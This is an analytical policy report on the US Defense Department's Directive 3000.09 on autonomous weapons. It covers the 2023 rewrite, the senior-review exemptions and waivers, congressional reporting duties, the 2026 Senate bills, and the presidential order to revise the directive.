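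The immediate reason for the rewrite was the Department of Defense's ten-year rule for directives. Horowitz told reporters that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven the release, according to Breaking Defense. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had published an article calling the deadline perfect timing for an update. *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* also mentions changes in the department and in the world.

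Horowitz gave more important reasons in 2025. The war in Ukraine had shown that jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot, which makes a weapon that can finish its task alone more useful. Campaigners had also misread the old directive. While some officials thought it banned autonomous weapons, campaigners seemed to think that the Pentagon was "stockpiling killer robots in the basement".

These reasons are compatible, but only the deadline required anyone to act. Outsiders who wanted changes were commenting on a revision that was due anyway, so no board or commission had to persuade the Pentagon to reopen the directive.

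### What changed in the text

The directive grew from 15 pages to 24. Lawfare described the aim as clarity rather than substantial change. That description fits most of the edits, but not all.

The clearest improvement is that officials now know where to take a weapon for review. Requests go to the under secretary for policy, and a new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group advises any armed service that asks whether its weapon needs review. Its members come from ten offices, including the general counsel, the chief tester, the AI office and four parts of the Joint Staff. The group has no vote on the weapon. In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*, Horowitz said its job was to "put the paper package together" for the senior officials who decide.

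The rewrite also dealt with weapons that might miss the review because nobody asked whether they needed it. The under secretary for acquisition must now ensure that the purchasing rules require a written record whenever a programme decides its weapon is exempt. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, compares this to adding a box to check. The record should make later audits easier, but the directive does not require anyone outside the programme to agree with the decision, and the working group advises only on request.

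The rewritten directive includes the AI ethical principles in full and requires the AI in any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to follow them. Scharre writes that it was previously unclear how the principles and the directive were related. An unnamed official quoted in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) pointed out that not every autonomous weapon will use AI, so some older designs fall outside this rule.

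The 2023 rewrite made the Defense Innovation Board's advice more binding than the 2020 memorandum had. Senior reviewers must now check a weapon against the principles before they approve it. Because the directive quotes the principles instead of only citing them, cancelling the memorandum would not by itself remove them from weapons policy. But the principles are still as vague as before. The directive requires the research and AI offices to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for them, which implies that the principles alone are not testable. Weapons exempt from the senior review must also comply, but no senior official has to confirm that they do.

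Several new definitions clarify when the rules apply. "Formal development" begins at a fixed milestone in a large programme and after the preliminary design review in a smaller one. "Fielding" means making a weapon available for operational use, however the department bought it, so a weapon labelled a prototype is still covered once troops depend on it. Scharre considers the definition of a "specific target group" the most significant clarification. The 2012 text allowed semi-autonomous weapons to attack such groups but did not define the term. The 2023 definition made explicit that it excludes general classes of target.

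Deleting "human" before "operator" changes almost nothing, though it looks alarming, because both versions define an operator as a person. The requirement for human judgment still includes the word "human". Campaigners also noticed that "shall" had become "will". A Pentagon official told them that this followed the department's style guide, which forbids "shall".

Other changes of wording matter more. The 2012 directive required testing to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected, while the 2023 version requires testing to "provide sufficient confidence" that the weapon will. Scharre calls this a softer requirement, and Human Rights Watch counts six uses of the new phrase. The new wording is more realistic, because no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in battle, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient. The directive makes the under secretary for research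 responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, which would limit that discretion if they were set.

Human Rights Watch also objected to the new definition of an "unintended engagement", the kind of accident the directive is meant to prevent. The old definition covered force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators did not mean to target. The new one covers force "against" them. The group fears that the term would no longer cover a strike that hits its intended target but also wrecks a nearby water plant. An official replied that the aim was to broaden the term. The group has a point about the grammar, but both versions also include unacceptable collateral damage, so a strike that causes seriously excessive damage still counts.

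The same review criticises the removal of the word "control" from several places. Most of the deleted phrases concerned strangers taking over a weapon, for example by hacking, which the new text covers as "interfering with the operation of the system". The directive still uses the word in its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, where the operator must keep control over the choice of targets. The edit therefore changed little in practice, but it reduced the directive's use of a word that the United States had been resisting in international talks. The official admitted that questions about the difference between "control" and "judgment" were part of the reason for the change.

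In a change that drew less attention, the new version drops the Department of Defense's 2012 safeguard against choosing new targets after a lost radio link. A drone designed to continue on its own after jamming now counts as having an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review. If a drone does so by accident, the directive's general rules about failures apply.

The new directive is clearly stricter in one respect, because a weapon must now finish its attack within an intended area as well as an intended time. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that roams without limits on time and place.

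### Which weapons need the senior review

Every autonomous weapon needs the review unless it falls under an exemption, and so does a weapon that can switch between autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. The Department of Defense lists four exemptions:

1. semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
2. supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets
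3. supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, and that select only equipment as targets
4. autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The 2012 text said that the exempt types of weapon "may be used", which helps to explain why Human Rights Watch thought only those types were allowed. The 2023 text says that they do not require the review. Horowitz told Defense One (2023) that his office wanted it to be clear that the list was one of exemptions, "rather than a list of what you can or can't do".

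The rewrite also widened the exemptions. In 2012 a supervised defensive weapon had to be on the ship or at the base it protected. The 2023 version allows it to be elsewhere on a network, so there may be nobody nearby to switch it off by hand if it malfunctions. Breaking Defense points out that such a weapon could still fire after losing contact with its supervisor. That would save lives if an enemy had jammed the network before a missile attack, but the weapon could also kill people by mistake, as Patriot air defence launchers did in 2003.

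The third exemption is new, and it is looser than the second. A weapon on a crewed ship is exempt from review only if it defends against sudden or massed attacks, but the exemption for uncrewed vehicles omits that condition. The omission is hard to justify, since an uncrewed vehicle has no crew to protect. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". He imagined a supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon for self-defence. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them, and the cannon would not have needed senior approval because a tank counts as equipment, even though, as the article notes, tanks usually have people inside.

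### Who signs, and what they must verify

Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, it needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The 2012 version required approval from the same three officials at both stages. The Pentagon had since split the old acquisition office in two, and the new text also gave the chairman's approval role to the vice chairman.

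| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it in the way forces plan to use the weapon | Controls, doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed for it |
| Time and area | The weapon can keep within the intended limits, or will stop or ask the operator | No separate item |
| People and objects nearby | Design and planned use account for the risks to them | No separate item |
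| Failures and tampering | The design minimises them | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can correct the software quickly |
| AI principles | Plans exist to ensure consistency | The use of AI will be consistent |
| Operators | No separate item | They have adequate training and controls they can readily understand |
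| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

Reviewers assess a design and plans at the first stage and results at the second. The risk to people and objects nearby is a new item, which Scharre welcomes because much of the worry about these weapons is that they will hit something other than their target. Oddly, this item appears only at the first stage, when nobody can yet know how the finished weapon behaves. The second list also omits the limits on time and area, but the directive's general testing rules cover them.

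A modified weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Scharre calls this addition "particularly consequential". It could matter a lot for software that engineers update every few weeks, but programme staff must first recognise that an update is substantial.

The deputy secretary can waive all of this "in cases of urgent military need". The directive neither defines that phrase nor sets a time limit on waivers. Under the 2012 version, all three approving officials had to request a waiver. The 2023 version replaces "and" with "or", so, as Scharre notes, any one of them can now request it, even if the others object.

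The waiver also became broader, because the 2023 clause dropped the 2012 exception for legal review. Another part of the directive still requires the armed services to have lawyers review every such weapon, but after a waiver senior officials no longer have to confirm that the review is finished. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report waivers to it.

### One drone, two answers

The directive's new flowchart turns the exemptions into four questions, and a single "yes" exempts a weapon from the senior review. Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, then dives into it. An operator chooses a square of countryside ten kilometres wide and a model of enemy rocket launcher, then launches the drone. For up to an hour, its software compares vehicles below with stored images. When the software finds a match, the drone attacks without anyone's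 further approval.

1. Does an earlier approval cover the drone, or will the Army use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon? No. The design is new, and the operator has selected a model of launcher, which is a type of target and not a specific group.
2. Is it a supervised weapon that protects people in a base or vehicle from a sudden or massed attack? No, it goes looking for targets.
3. Is it a supervised weapon that defends an uncrewed vehicle? No.
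4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? No, it carries a warhead.

The drone therefore needs senior review. The Army can build and fly prototypes first, since the directive does not regulate research or experiments. But it may not begin formal development until the three officials are satisfied that, for example, the drone will stay inside its square and the plan for using it accounts for civilian lorries that resemble the launcher. They would also want to know what the drone does after an hour without a match. If they approve development, the drone must still pass the second review before troops receive it.

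If the drone instead sends the operator a picture of each launcher it finds, and cannot attack a launcher until the operator selects it, the answer to the first question becomes "yes" because the weapon is now semi-autonomous. The Army records the exemption and goes through the normal purchasing process, although the airframe, warhead and recognition software are unchanged.

It is less clear whether the drone needs review if its software can still attack unaided but the Army orders its troops never to use that mode. The directive requires review of weapons with both kinds of mode, which suggests that it does. But the exemption and the flowchart both depend on how the Army intends to use the weapon. The question matters for weapons such as the Altius drone that Just Security discusses. A commander who switched on the autonomous mode without approval would breach the directive, but by then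 the Army could have bought thousands of the drones without any senior official having examined that mode.

### What outsiders had asked for

Human Rights Watch had set out its objections in 2013. The table compares those objections and two other pieces of outside advice with the 2023 text.

| Request or complaint | Source | 2023 text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the directive | Council on Foreign Relations | Reissued | Adopted |
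| Ethical principles for military AI | Defense Innovation Board | The Pentagon's reworded principles, in full | Modified |
| Ban fully autonomous weapons | Human Rights Watch | Bans no weapon | Ignored |
| Waivers leave loopholes | Human Rights Watch | Waiver kept, and easier to request | Ignored |
| Define the "appropriate" level of human judgment | Human Rights Watch | No definition | Ignored |
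| Exports could spread the weapons | Human Rights Watch | Usual approvals for arms sales | Ignored |
| The CIA is not covered | Human Rights Watch | Still covers only the Defense Department | Ignored |

The first row is weak evidence of influence, because the ten-year rule required some action anyway. The last row is slightly unfair to the Pentagon, which cannot write rules for the CIA.

By then, Human Rights Watch had joined calls for a treaty banning weapons that operate without meaningful human control and weapons that target people. The directive allows both with senior approval. It treats weapons that target people more strictly, but mainly by relaxing the rules for other weapons. Human Rights Watch conceded that the exemption for defensive weapons may be legitimate and welcomed the new geographic limit, but called the directive as a whole an inadequate response. It also noted that more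 than 70 countries wanted a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions.

Most of the changes that made it into the directive solved problems for people inside the department. Scharre infers from the number of clarifications about process that officials had been asking how to carry out a review. The only substantial outside advice to reach the directive was the set of AI principles, which were already official policy.

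### Horowitz's defence of the original approach

Horowitz said in 2022 that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound, and the CSIS commentary of that year described this as generally good news. When the new version came out, he called it "not a major policy change" and stressed that it does not prohibit any particular weapon.

Horowitz argues that the review asks for nothing unusual. Any weapon should work as intended and be usable within the law, and the reviewers follow what he calls a simple checklist based on existing rules. He considers a separate ban unnecessary because a weapon that forces could not use lawfully would fail the legal review. Long-standing defensive systems can skip the extra step because the ordinary checks are enough for them. Horowitz also expects the reviewers to find some proposals much easier to approve than others, since it is easier to show that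 software can reliably recognise a warship than to show that it can tell a fighter from a civilian.

Horowitz argues that even if the checklist only repeats existing rules, the review makes senior leaders take a second look at weapons that might "raise eyebrows", and that troops will trust a weapon more if it has passed. The review has a real benefit because a general safety rule is easy to neglect when no particular person has to vouch for compliance, and here three named officials must do so twice.

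The defence is weaker against critics who want some weapons ruled out altogether. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots told Breaking Defense that the directive is "not a policy of self-restraint", and Horowitz hardly disagrees. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thinks the rewrite was meant to help bring these weapons into service. He told Breaking Defense that it gives project managers a "green light", since they now know which criteria they must meet. Horowitz would probably accept much of that description, because he wants the armed forces to adopt autonomy faster. He and these critics disagree about whether the judgment of a few senior officials is enough protection.

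### Has any weapon gone through the review?

The clearest public answer dates from March 2019, when the directive was more than six years old. The Army had prompted headlines about killing machines by advertising for technology to help ground vehicles find and engage targets at least three times faster. In Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019), a reporter asked whether the waiver clause meant that secret programmes might already include lethal AI. Elissa Smith, a Pentagon spokesperson, replied that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review".

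Perhaps no weapon had reached the point of review. Breaking Defense observed in 2023 that even the most advanced programmes, such as the Air Force's planned drone wingmen and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, were still experimental. Other weapons were semi-autonomous or fell under the defensive exemptions. If so, the rule was untested, and six years without a review do not show whether it was strict or lax.

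The armed forces may also have avoided building anything that would need the review. The 2019 article argues that the real barrier was cultural, because officers wanted machines to help people, not replace them. If so, the directive deserves little credit for the restraint and would offer little protection once officers changed their minds. Horowitz puts more weight on fear of bureaucracy and on the false belief that the directive banned autonomous weapons. If he is right, the directive did much to deter development even though nobody ever applied it, and the rewrite weakened that effect by making the process easier and the text clearer.

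It may also be that a weapon should have had a review and nobody noticed, because the old purchasing system didn't prompt anyone to check whether it needed one. If so, the 2012 rule had the weakness that the new record-keeping duty is meant to correct.

Breaking Defense also raised the possibility of waivers. A weapon with a waiver would not have been "required" to undergo the review, so the 2019 statement could be literally true even if the deputy secretary had excused several weapons. This would be the most damaging explanation, because the rule would have bound the department only when its second-highest official wanted it to. But it seems the least likely, because Smith was answering a question about secret weapons and waivers, and at that time three senior officials had to join in requesting a waiver.

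In 2023 the Pentagon stopped answering questions about its reviews of autonomous weapons. At a briefing for campaign groups on 30 January, five days after the new directive took effect, an official said he could not comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* describes months of similar replies. Horowitz said that summer that there were always "lots of conversations" about different systems, but would not discuss any of them. In September a spokesperson declined to say whether any weapon had gone through the review, and gave no explicit reason.

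An unnamed Pentagon expert on autonomy said slightly more at a conference in August, telling DefenseScoop, "We have started that process", and adding that the details were classified. The expert may have meant that a weapon was under review, or only that the working group had begun to meet and give advice. If reviews were under way, the directive had begun to affect weapons directly, but outsiders could not tell whether a weapon had been approved, refused or granted a waiver.

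The need to keep particular weapons secret does not explain why the department would not give a total. An enemy could learn from a list of weapons, but a total would not identify any of them, and in 2019 the Pentagon had been willing to say that the number was zero. The most likely reason for the change is that the number was no longer zero, or that officials expected it to rise and did not want to be asked about it each time.

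## Congress and the move from directive to statute

By late 2023 the Pentagon would no longer tell reporters whether any weapon had gone through the senior review in Directive 3000.09, but Congress can require an answer by law. The defence authorization acts for 2024, 2025 and 2026 required the department to report on how it changes, applies and waives the directive. In June 2026 a Senate committee voted to write much of the directive's content into law. The proposal had not been enacted by 8 December.

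### What changes when a directive becomes law

The secretary or deputy secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without asking Congress. If Congress enacted the same words, the department could still issue directives on autonomy, but they would have to comply with the statute, and only Congress could remove a requirement. The directive now lets the deputy secretary waive senior review of a weapon. Under a statute, officials could waive a requirement only if Congress allowed it, and only on the terms Congress set.

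Pete Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that do not come from statute, so it could apparently waive the senior review without using the directive's own waiver clause, although it could not waive a review that Congress had enacted.

If Congress wrote the Pentagon directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute, an official who ignored it would be breaking the law, not just departing from policy. That would give the department's lawyers a firmer reason to object, and congressional committees a firmer reason to hold hearings or withhold money. The phrase would still be as hard to apply as it is in the directive.

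### Three duties to report

Congress began by asking for information. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on AI provisions in the annual defence acts, describes three reporting duties, each adding to the one before. All three reports go to the "congressional defense committees", the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers.

| Defence act | Trigger | Deadline | What the committees receive |
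|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Any change to the directive | 30 days after the change | A briefing that describes the change and gives the reasons |
| 2025 | None; the duty recurs | Every year until the end of 2029 | A report on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons, including weapons with a waiver |
| 2026 | Any waiver | 30 days after the waiver | A written notice with the reasons, the weapon and the expected duration |

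Under the 2024 duty, the Pentagon can wait up to a month after a change to the directive takes effect before telling the committees, so they have no right to comment on a draft. The duty will apply to the new version that the president ordered in June 2026.

The yearly report is the broadest of the three because it covers both weapons that passed the review and weapons that did not go through it. Congress widened it in the 2026 act to include legal reviews. That was a sensible addition, since the 2023 directive had dropped the rule that a waiver could not cover the legal review.

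The duty to give notice of waivers became law on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* gives the full text. Congress placed the duty in title 10 of the U.S. Code, the permanent law on the armed forces, with no end date. It covers waivers under the directive "or any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by renaming or renumbering the policy. The notice must be unclassified, but the secretary may add a classified annex.

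The duty to tell Congress about waivers still has gaps. If the deputy secretary waives the review for a loitering munition in March and expects the waiver to last six months, the committees hear about it by April. But section 1061 requires no further notice, even if the waiver is still in effect two years later. Basumallik and colleagues point out that an old waiver might not appear in the yearly reports either. They propose that the Pentagon tell Congress whenever it extends a waiver and give regular updates on any waiver without an end date.

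A larger gap is that the duty to notify Congress applies only when somebody issues a waiver "under" the directive. If a new version of the directive exempted more weapons from review, those weapons would need no waiver, and Congress would hear of the change but not of the individual weapons. The Pentagon might also argue that a decision of the Barrier Removal Board is not a waiver under the directive. That would be a strained reading of what Congress wanted, but the text does not clearly exclude it.

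Section 1061 sets no penalty for a late or missing notice, and Basumallik and colleagues mention none for the other two duties. But Congress has other ways to apply pressure. War on the Rocks notes that the Senate's defence bill for 2027 restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives. The table of contents in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) shows that the committee would limit travel money for officials including the under secretary for research and engineering, who helps approve autonomous weapons before development. Congress could attach the same kind of restriction to a missing waiver notice.

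The public has learned little from these reporting duties so far. Basumallik and colleagues reviewed them in July 2026 and cited no notice or report that had become public. Section 1061 makes the waiver notice unclassified but does not require anyone to publish it. Some members of Congress should by now know how many lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved, but outsiders know little more than they did in 2023.

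Another part of the 2026 act illustrates how much such duties depend on a few interested members. Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. The committee's report, due in January 2027, must include safeguards to "maintain appropriate human decision-making". Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed, though the act did not require the Pentagon to announce it. Senator Jim Banks had written to Hegseth in March to ask for a briefing within 60 days, and a letter like that may do more than the deadline to make the Pentagon act.

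The same act gave ethical principles a small place in statute. It requires a Pentagon team to produce a framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, which must cover compliance with ethical principles, among other things. But the assessments Congress required by January 2028 apply only to systems with at least 500 users a year inside the department, so software in a weapon with a few dozen trained operators could easily fall below the threshold.

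### What the Senate committee approved in June 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its defence bill for 2027 on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill includes a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI that repeats parts of the directive and adds some duties.

| Part of the framework | In the 2023 directive? |
|---|---|
| People exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Yes, in the same words |
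| Commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force | Not in those words |
| Operators can supervise, intervene, end an engagement and take manual control | Partly |
| The system keeps records of target selection data and logic | No |
| Senior officials review weapons | Yes |
| Realistic tests against an enemy who adapts | Yes; the framework adds criteria |
| A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | No |

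Most of the text came from the bill Jack Reed and Chris Coons had introduced two days earlier. The committee also included substantial portions of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" is the easiest part to trace to Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits him with adding a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Bill Sponsor lists separate sections on autonomous weapons policy and on human oversight of the use of force. Kelly's provision is probably the second, though the section's title is weak evidence for this.

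The record of target selection in the Coons–Reed bill resembles the permanent record of a machine's reasoning that the Defense Science Board recommended in 2016. Nothing indicates that the senators got the idea from the board. Another bill introduced on the same day has almost the same wording on records, so the phrase was probably circulating among Senate offices that spring.

An incident repository could be the most useful addition. When a weapon malfunctions in one programme, engineers in another are unlikely to hear about it unless someone collects such cases. Near misses are especially valuable because they reveal a fault before anyone is hurt.

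The rule on supervision might change practice the most. The directive does not require supervision of every autonomous weapon. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee would require covered systems to allow supervision and include some way to intervene or terminate. A missile that looks for its own target after launch and cannot be recalled, an example Michael Horowitz gives, would have difficulty meeting that requirement. The Pentagon has good reason to oppose the rule if it covers such missiles, but a rule that exempts them would be much closer to current policy.

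The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous technologies, and Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) reports that the bill would set up a new command for autonomous systems. The framework mostly sets out how the Pentagon should approve and operate lethal autonomous weapons, on the assumption that it will have many of them.

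The House's lighter bill would give the Pentagon a year to update the directive and would list subjects for the new version to cover, including a procedure for identifying the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. Basumallik and colleagues found that the Senate markup had a "more defined substantive floor". Because the House would leave the Pentagon to write the rule, a later defence secretary could change it.

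### Two rival bills

Several other senators introduced bills in the same few weeks, and two of these show how differently Congress could legislate on military autonomy. Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, on 8 June. Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) on 2 June.

| Point | HALO Act | Gillibrand's bill |
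|---|---|---|
| Scope | Weapons that use AI to recommend, rank or attack targets | Autonomous weapons, and also targeting software, some cyber operations and other risky uses |
| Approval | The directive's officials, before development and again before fielding | One official of at least under secretary rank, before deployment |
| Human role | A named commander has ultimate judgment and control | Trained operators have clear procedures to override or stop the system |
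| Telling Congress | Reports every six months on fielded systems that do not comply | Notice 15 days before first deployment, or up to 48 hours after it in extraordinary circumstances |

The HALO Act follows the directive closely and tightens it in several places. It keeps the four exemptions from senior review, but a weapon that defends a base or a crewed ship would lose its exemption if its engagement zone included a densely populated area or essential civilian infrastructure. Reviewers would then have to certify that the weapon can tell military targets from civilians. The bill also brings back a safeguard the Pentagon dropped in 2023, against weapons choosing new targets after they lose their radio link.

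Schiff's bill would also require a weapon to meet the AI ethical principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, even if a later secretary weakened the text. The secretary would have to publish any revision 30 days before it took effect. This would do more to make the Defense Innovation Board's advice binding than anything the Pentagon has done. The principles would still need testable requirements, which the bill requires the department's AI office to write.

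The bill's most ambitious idea is the designated commander, a named officer who is accountable for each engagement, or class of engagements, however much the software contributed. That officer must exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force. American officials had long avoided the word "control" in this sense, so putting it into law would be a significant change. But the bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon. If that definition is read literally, the commander could be a general far from the fighting who commands thousands of drones. A general in that position can be accountable for the drones' operating rules but can hardly control each strike.

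Other parts look hastily drafted. One exception covers defensive systems that must act too quickly for a person to approve, provided that no death or serious injury is foreseeable. It lists systems that defend against incoming munitions and, as a separate item, "unmanned aircraft systems". Schiff presumably meant defences against drones, but the wording exempts the drones themselves.

The HALO Act has no waiver clause. If the secretary could not confirm that a weapon already in use met the main requirements, the department would have to stop using it immediately. But the secretary would also have to send Congress a repair plan with any justification for "continued use of the system" in the meantime. These provisions seem to conflict. A Pentagon lawyer would probably rely on the second, which would in effect give the department a waiver with no time limit.

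Gillibrand's bill covers more than the directive because it includes software that recommends targets even when a person fires. Such software can influence who gets killed as much as an autonomous drone does, but Directive 3000.09 does not require senior approval for it unless it is part of a weapon that needs the review. The bill's approval process is less demanding, however. It requires only one official to sign, and only before deployment, when the Pentagon may already have spent years and a lot of money on the system. Under the directive, officials review the design before formal development, when rejecting it would still cost little.

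Her proposal would require notice to Congress fifteen days before deployment, which would give a committee chair time to call the secretary. The notices that Congress has required since 2024 come after the fact. But the proposed duty applies only to the first deployment of a category of application, so if the Pentagon defined its categories broadly, Congress might be told about the first armed drone swarm but not later ones.

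### The negotiated text of 8 December

The full Senate never passed the committee's bill. On 14 July a vote to move ahead with it failed 50 to 46, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026); such votes need 60 to succeed. The House passed its own bill eight days later. Negotiators therefore had to combine the House bill with one that only a Senate committee had approved. The autonomous weapons framework was in the committee's bill.

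On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee released what they called the negotiated language. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, describes the text that the House committee published that day as final, despite the differences that Aviation Week reported. None of this was law yet, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a draft bill without a number.

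Some of the committee's other provisions survived the negotiations, at least as sections with the same title. One writes the Pentagon's merged advisory board into law, and another concerns an alternative route for testing new weapons. The text also has a section on operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels.

It is unconfirmed whether the negotiators kept the autonomous weapons framework. The Senate committee's short announcement does not mention it, and the June bill does not show what they agreed to. They could have taken the Senate's detailed rules, the House's order to update the directive, some mixture of the two, or neither. Unless the framework becomes law, the Pentagon can still change Directive 3000.09 alone, subject to its duties to notify Congress.

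### Should the rules be in a statute?

Recent events support the case for a statute. The Arms Control Association attributes the wave of Senate bills to growing unease about the Trump administration's changes to Pentagon policy on AI. After Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" terms, the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. If the law is the only limit on how a model is used, its content matters a good deal. Most American rules on autonomous weapons are currently policy rather than statute. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to use the 2027 act to change that.

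The case for a directive is that technology changes faster than Congress legislates. Basumallik and colleagues warn that standards set in legislation can go out of date and be hard to change. They suggest that Congress could codify all or part of the directive but let the Pentagon depart from it for good reason. They also suggest that a detailed law could expire after a year or two unless renewed.

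The directive's history suggests that the risk of a statute going out of date is real but limited. The directive's central standard and main definitions have barely changed since 2012, despite two later versions and major advances in AI, so Congress would have lost little by writing them into law in 2012. The job titles, offices and procedure for requesting a review did go out of date, and testing methods will probably age even faster. The stronger proposal is therefore a short statute that requires human judgment, senior review, records and notice to Congress, and leaves the procedures to a directive.

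An expiry date would make Congress review the law, but if the two parties could not agree on a new version, the protections would lapse without anyone having to vote against them. The first directive carried a similar risk until the Pentagon removed its expiry clause in 2017.

Waivers are a harder problem. The Senate markup does not directly address the directive's waiver process, and Basumallik and colleagues think it is unclear whether that process would survive. A statute that allowed no waivers could keep a useful defensive weapon from troops under attack. A statute that left the question open would be in one way worse, because officials would settle it themselves under pressure. Another of the 2026 Senate bills offers a reasonable model. It limits each waiver to a year, so a deputy secretary who needed longer would have to make the decision again.

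The most awkward objection is that the office responsible for testing may not have enough money to do it properly. The committee's framework makes the director of operational test and evaluation responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as expected against a capable enemy. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. With a third of its money and a new legal duty, the office could test slowly and delay weapons that troops need, or test superficially and approve weapons that it barely understands.

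This is a serious objection to relying on a statute alone, but it is not a reason to prefer the directive, which already gives the same director the job of developing realistic test standards, so the cut would do harm under either. A statute would at least let Congress ask why the office had not done what the law required. Congress also does not have to accept the budget request, and Coons, whose bill supplied most of the framework, is the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that handles defence spending.

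## The 2026 presidential order to revise the American directive

While senators were drafting bills to put Directive 3000.09 into law, President Donald Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite it. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which he signed on 5 June 2026, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and called for a review every year. Web and news searches on 6 December found no revised directive, but these did not cover the Pentagon's own list of current issuances. The 2023 text therefore seems to have remained in force three months after the deadline.

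### What the memorandum orders

The White House memorandum has one sentence on the directive. It requires an update that accounts for AI's "rapidly evolving capabilities", ensures the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and fits the memorandum's general policy. The sentence does not mention human judgment, the senior review or waivers, so the secretary could tighten those rules, loosen them or leave them unchanged and still claim to have complied.

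The general policy doesn't settle the matter either, because one part requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while another requires all the AI they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines all four words. A controllable system is one that people can monitor and take corrective action on, and a robust system keeps performing in varied circumstances, including conditions outside its intended use. The Defense Innovation Board had asked for robustness in 2019, but the Pentagon replaced it with "effectiveness".

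Turning these definitions into requirements for every weapon would make the directive stricter than it is now. A missile that nobody can monitor or recall after launch would have trouble meeting those requirements. If the drafters started from the passage on barriers instead, they would probably look first at the senior review.

The memorandum set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive but gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Much of the directive is about testing, so an update issued on time would have come out before the methods it needed. A classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" was also due within 90 days. If the annex deals with weapons, part of the new policy may never become public.

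NSPM-11 binds the secretary, and only the president can excuse a delay. It does not require the secretary to report that the update is finished, and it sets no consequence for missing the deadline. Its rules on contracts are much stricter. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy. Any exception lasts a year at most, and the head of the agency must report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. The government therefore controls exceptions for software suppliers more tightly than waivers of the senior weapons review under Directive 3000.09, which have no time limit.

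### Three months past the deadline

The simplest explanation for the missing text is that 90 days was too short. On the Pentagon's standard timetable of 160 working days, a draft begun on 5 June would not be ready for signature until late January 2027. Alternatively, the secretary may have signed something without releasing it, though the Department of Defense cleared the 2023 version for publication. In that case the congressional defence committees would probably know, because the department must tell them about any change within 30 days, but the committees do not have to tell anyone else.

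The department has moved faster on organisation. On 30 November two officials who report directly to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set dates for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January and to have the command operating by October 2027. The officials wrote that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

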